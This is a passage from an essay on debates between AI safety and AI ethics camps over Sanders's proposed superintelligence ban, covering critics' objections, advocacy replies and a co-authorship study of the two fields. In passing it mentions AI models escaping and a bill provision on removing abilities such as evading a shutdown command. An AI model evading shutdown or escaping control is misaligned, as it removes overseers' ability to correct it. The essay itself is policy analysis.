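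Part of Maréchal's criticism was that Sanders expects AI to become conscious, but in the passage that prompted her remark he talked only about machines smarter than people. Loss of control does not depend on consciousness. Bender and Hanna also doubt that today's systems are on the way to superintelligence. Bender described agents as text-"extruding" machines that somebody has connected to other software so that they take random actions. Answering this doubt requires evidence about what the systems can do, which an anti-corporate framing does not provide by naming the companies.

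Within the same few weeks, Maréchal rejected Sanders's anti-corporate argument about extinction and welcomed his anti-corporate argument about jobs. He made the jobs argument at a different event, a press conference with leaders of unions representing nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. She was impressed by the event's message that the industry wants to destroy labor as an economic and political force, although a few phrases in his opening remarks sounded to her like doomer slogans.

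### Which objections the framing answers

| Objection | What an anti-corporate campaigner can reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction talk distracts from present harms | The campaign covers both and blames the same companies | Partly answered: readers do not seem distracted, but lawmakers' time is limited |
| It lets the largest companies write the rules | The campaign wants rules that would stop those companies | Mostly answered, except for licensing |
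| It rests on longtermism and transhumanism | Living people are reason enough, and Sanders attacks transhumanism | Answered as an argument |
| Its donors are longtermists or AI investors | None so far | Left standing |
| It treats superintelligence as destiny | A ban treats it as a choice | Mostly answered |
| It blames machines for what people do | Executives would face prison | Partly answered |
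| It exaggerates what AI can do | Naming the companies does not help | Left standing |

The framing is strongest against objections about power, which it largely borrowed from AI ethics, and weakest against objections about the reliability of the evidence and the campaign's funding.

### Replies to the superintelligence ban

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI ethics researchers, or the staff of groups that campaign on surveillance and discrimination, about Sanders's ban or any other anti-corporate warning about extinction. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them signed the appeals of 2025 and 2026 either. The evidence of alienation or reconciliation consists of statements by a few individuals and organizations that chose to speak.

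Some advocates have moved closer to accepting warnings of catastrophic risk. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group founded by Ralph Nader, has long campaigned against corporate power. According to Common Dreams, JB Branch, who leads the group's work on federal AI policy, responded to new warnings from AI researchers in September 2026 by complaining that lawmakers had heard from several insiders and still done nothing. He treated the warnings as a reason for action, whereas Bender and Hanna treat them as hype. The same month, Fight for the Future asked people to distrust the industry's leaders but believe in the danger.

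Other replies accept part of the case. The Common Dreams contributor who reminded Sanders that AI has owners also praised him for refusing to treat the escapes of AI models as normal, and accepted all the documented harms he listed. But the contributor objected to ranking superintelligence first, arguing that films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* have taught people to imagine a superior mind as ruthless because the films modeled it on the people who already run the world. On this view, Sanders's fear of superintelligence reflects the people who run the AI companies.

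Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated claims for AI, opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), though he did not call it a distraction. He thought a permanent ban by one country went too far, but he was open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, and wanted a federal AI agency. Marcus had already signed the 2023 pause letter, so his openness to a pause is not a sign that the critics are changing their minds, but it does show that a person can think today's AI is overrated and still want the government to restrain it.

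Some of the disagreement is about who would be in charge. Gebru and her colleagues wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes an advisory board of AI experts and an agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. The bill could give a gig worker or a wrongly arrested man a seat on that board without giving anything up, and this might persuade some of its critics.

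In Jacobin, Phillips urged the left not to treat whistleblowers from AI companies as "tech bros", or construction workers who build data centers as class traitors. He wanted both unions and regulators to put pressure on the companies. His plea suggests that such accusations were common enough to need an answer.

### How often the two fields work together

The quarrel is easier to measure among academics because their co-authorships are on record. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of keywords, and then a language model, to find the 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labeled the 9.5 percent that contained keywords from both fields as mixed, then mapped the co-authorships.

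Their best-known figure is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field, and they conclude that the divide exists in how researchers work as well as how they argue. But they also classify 51 percent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, which suggests the fields are less separate than that figure implies. The published percentages for safety (73.5), ethics (68.2) and the whole network (83.1) fit together exactly if every author is counted in only one field. They therefore probably assigned mixed authors to one field, so some of the collaborations "within" a field would involve people who work on both.

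Roytburg and Miller also find that a chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connects 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffle the field labels at random. The gap is real but modest. They stress that the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels, the figure is still nearly 53 percent, so most academic networks of this shape would probably depend on a few well-connected people too.

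The study does not measure anyone's opinions about extinction or corporations. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could write a paper together and still disagree strongly about Sanders. Many of the safety papers the study covers are about problems such as making a model resist misuse, and its data end before the campaigns of 2026.

Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from AI safety engineers, who often find that calls for justice or inclusion give them nothing specific to build. An anti-corporate campaign avoids this problem because it asks legislators to act instead of engineers. But if they are right that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, a shared argument about corporate power will not remove them. They recommend joint conferences and tests that require a model both to treat groups fairly and to resist misuse. They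 also suggest that ethics researchers use the safety field's tools for looking inside models to find hidden bias. Working together on such projects would give people in each field better reasons to trust the other than a shared slogan would.
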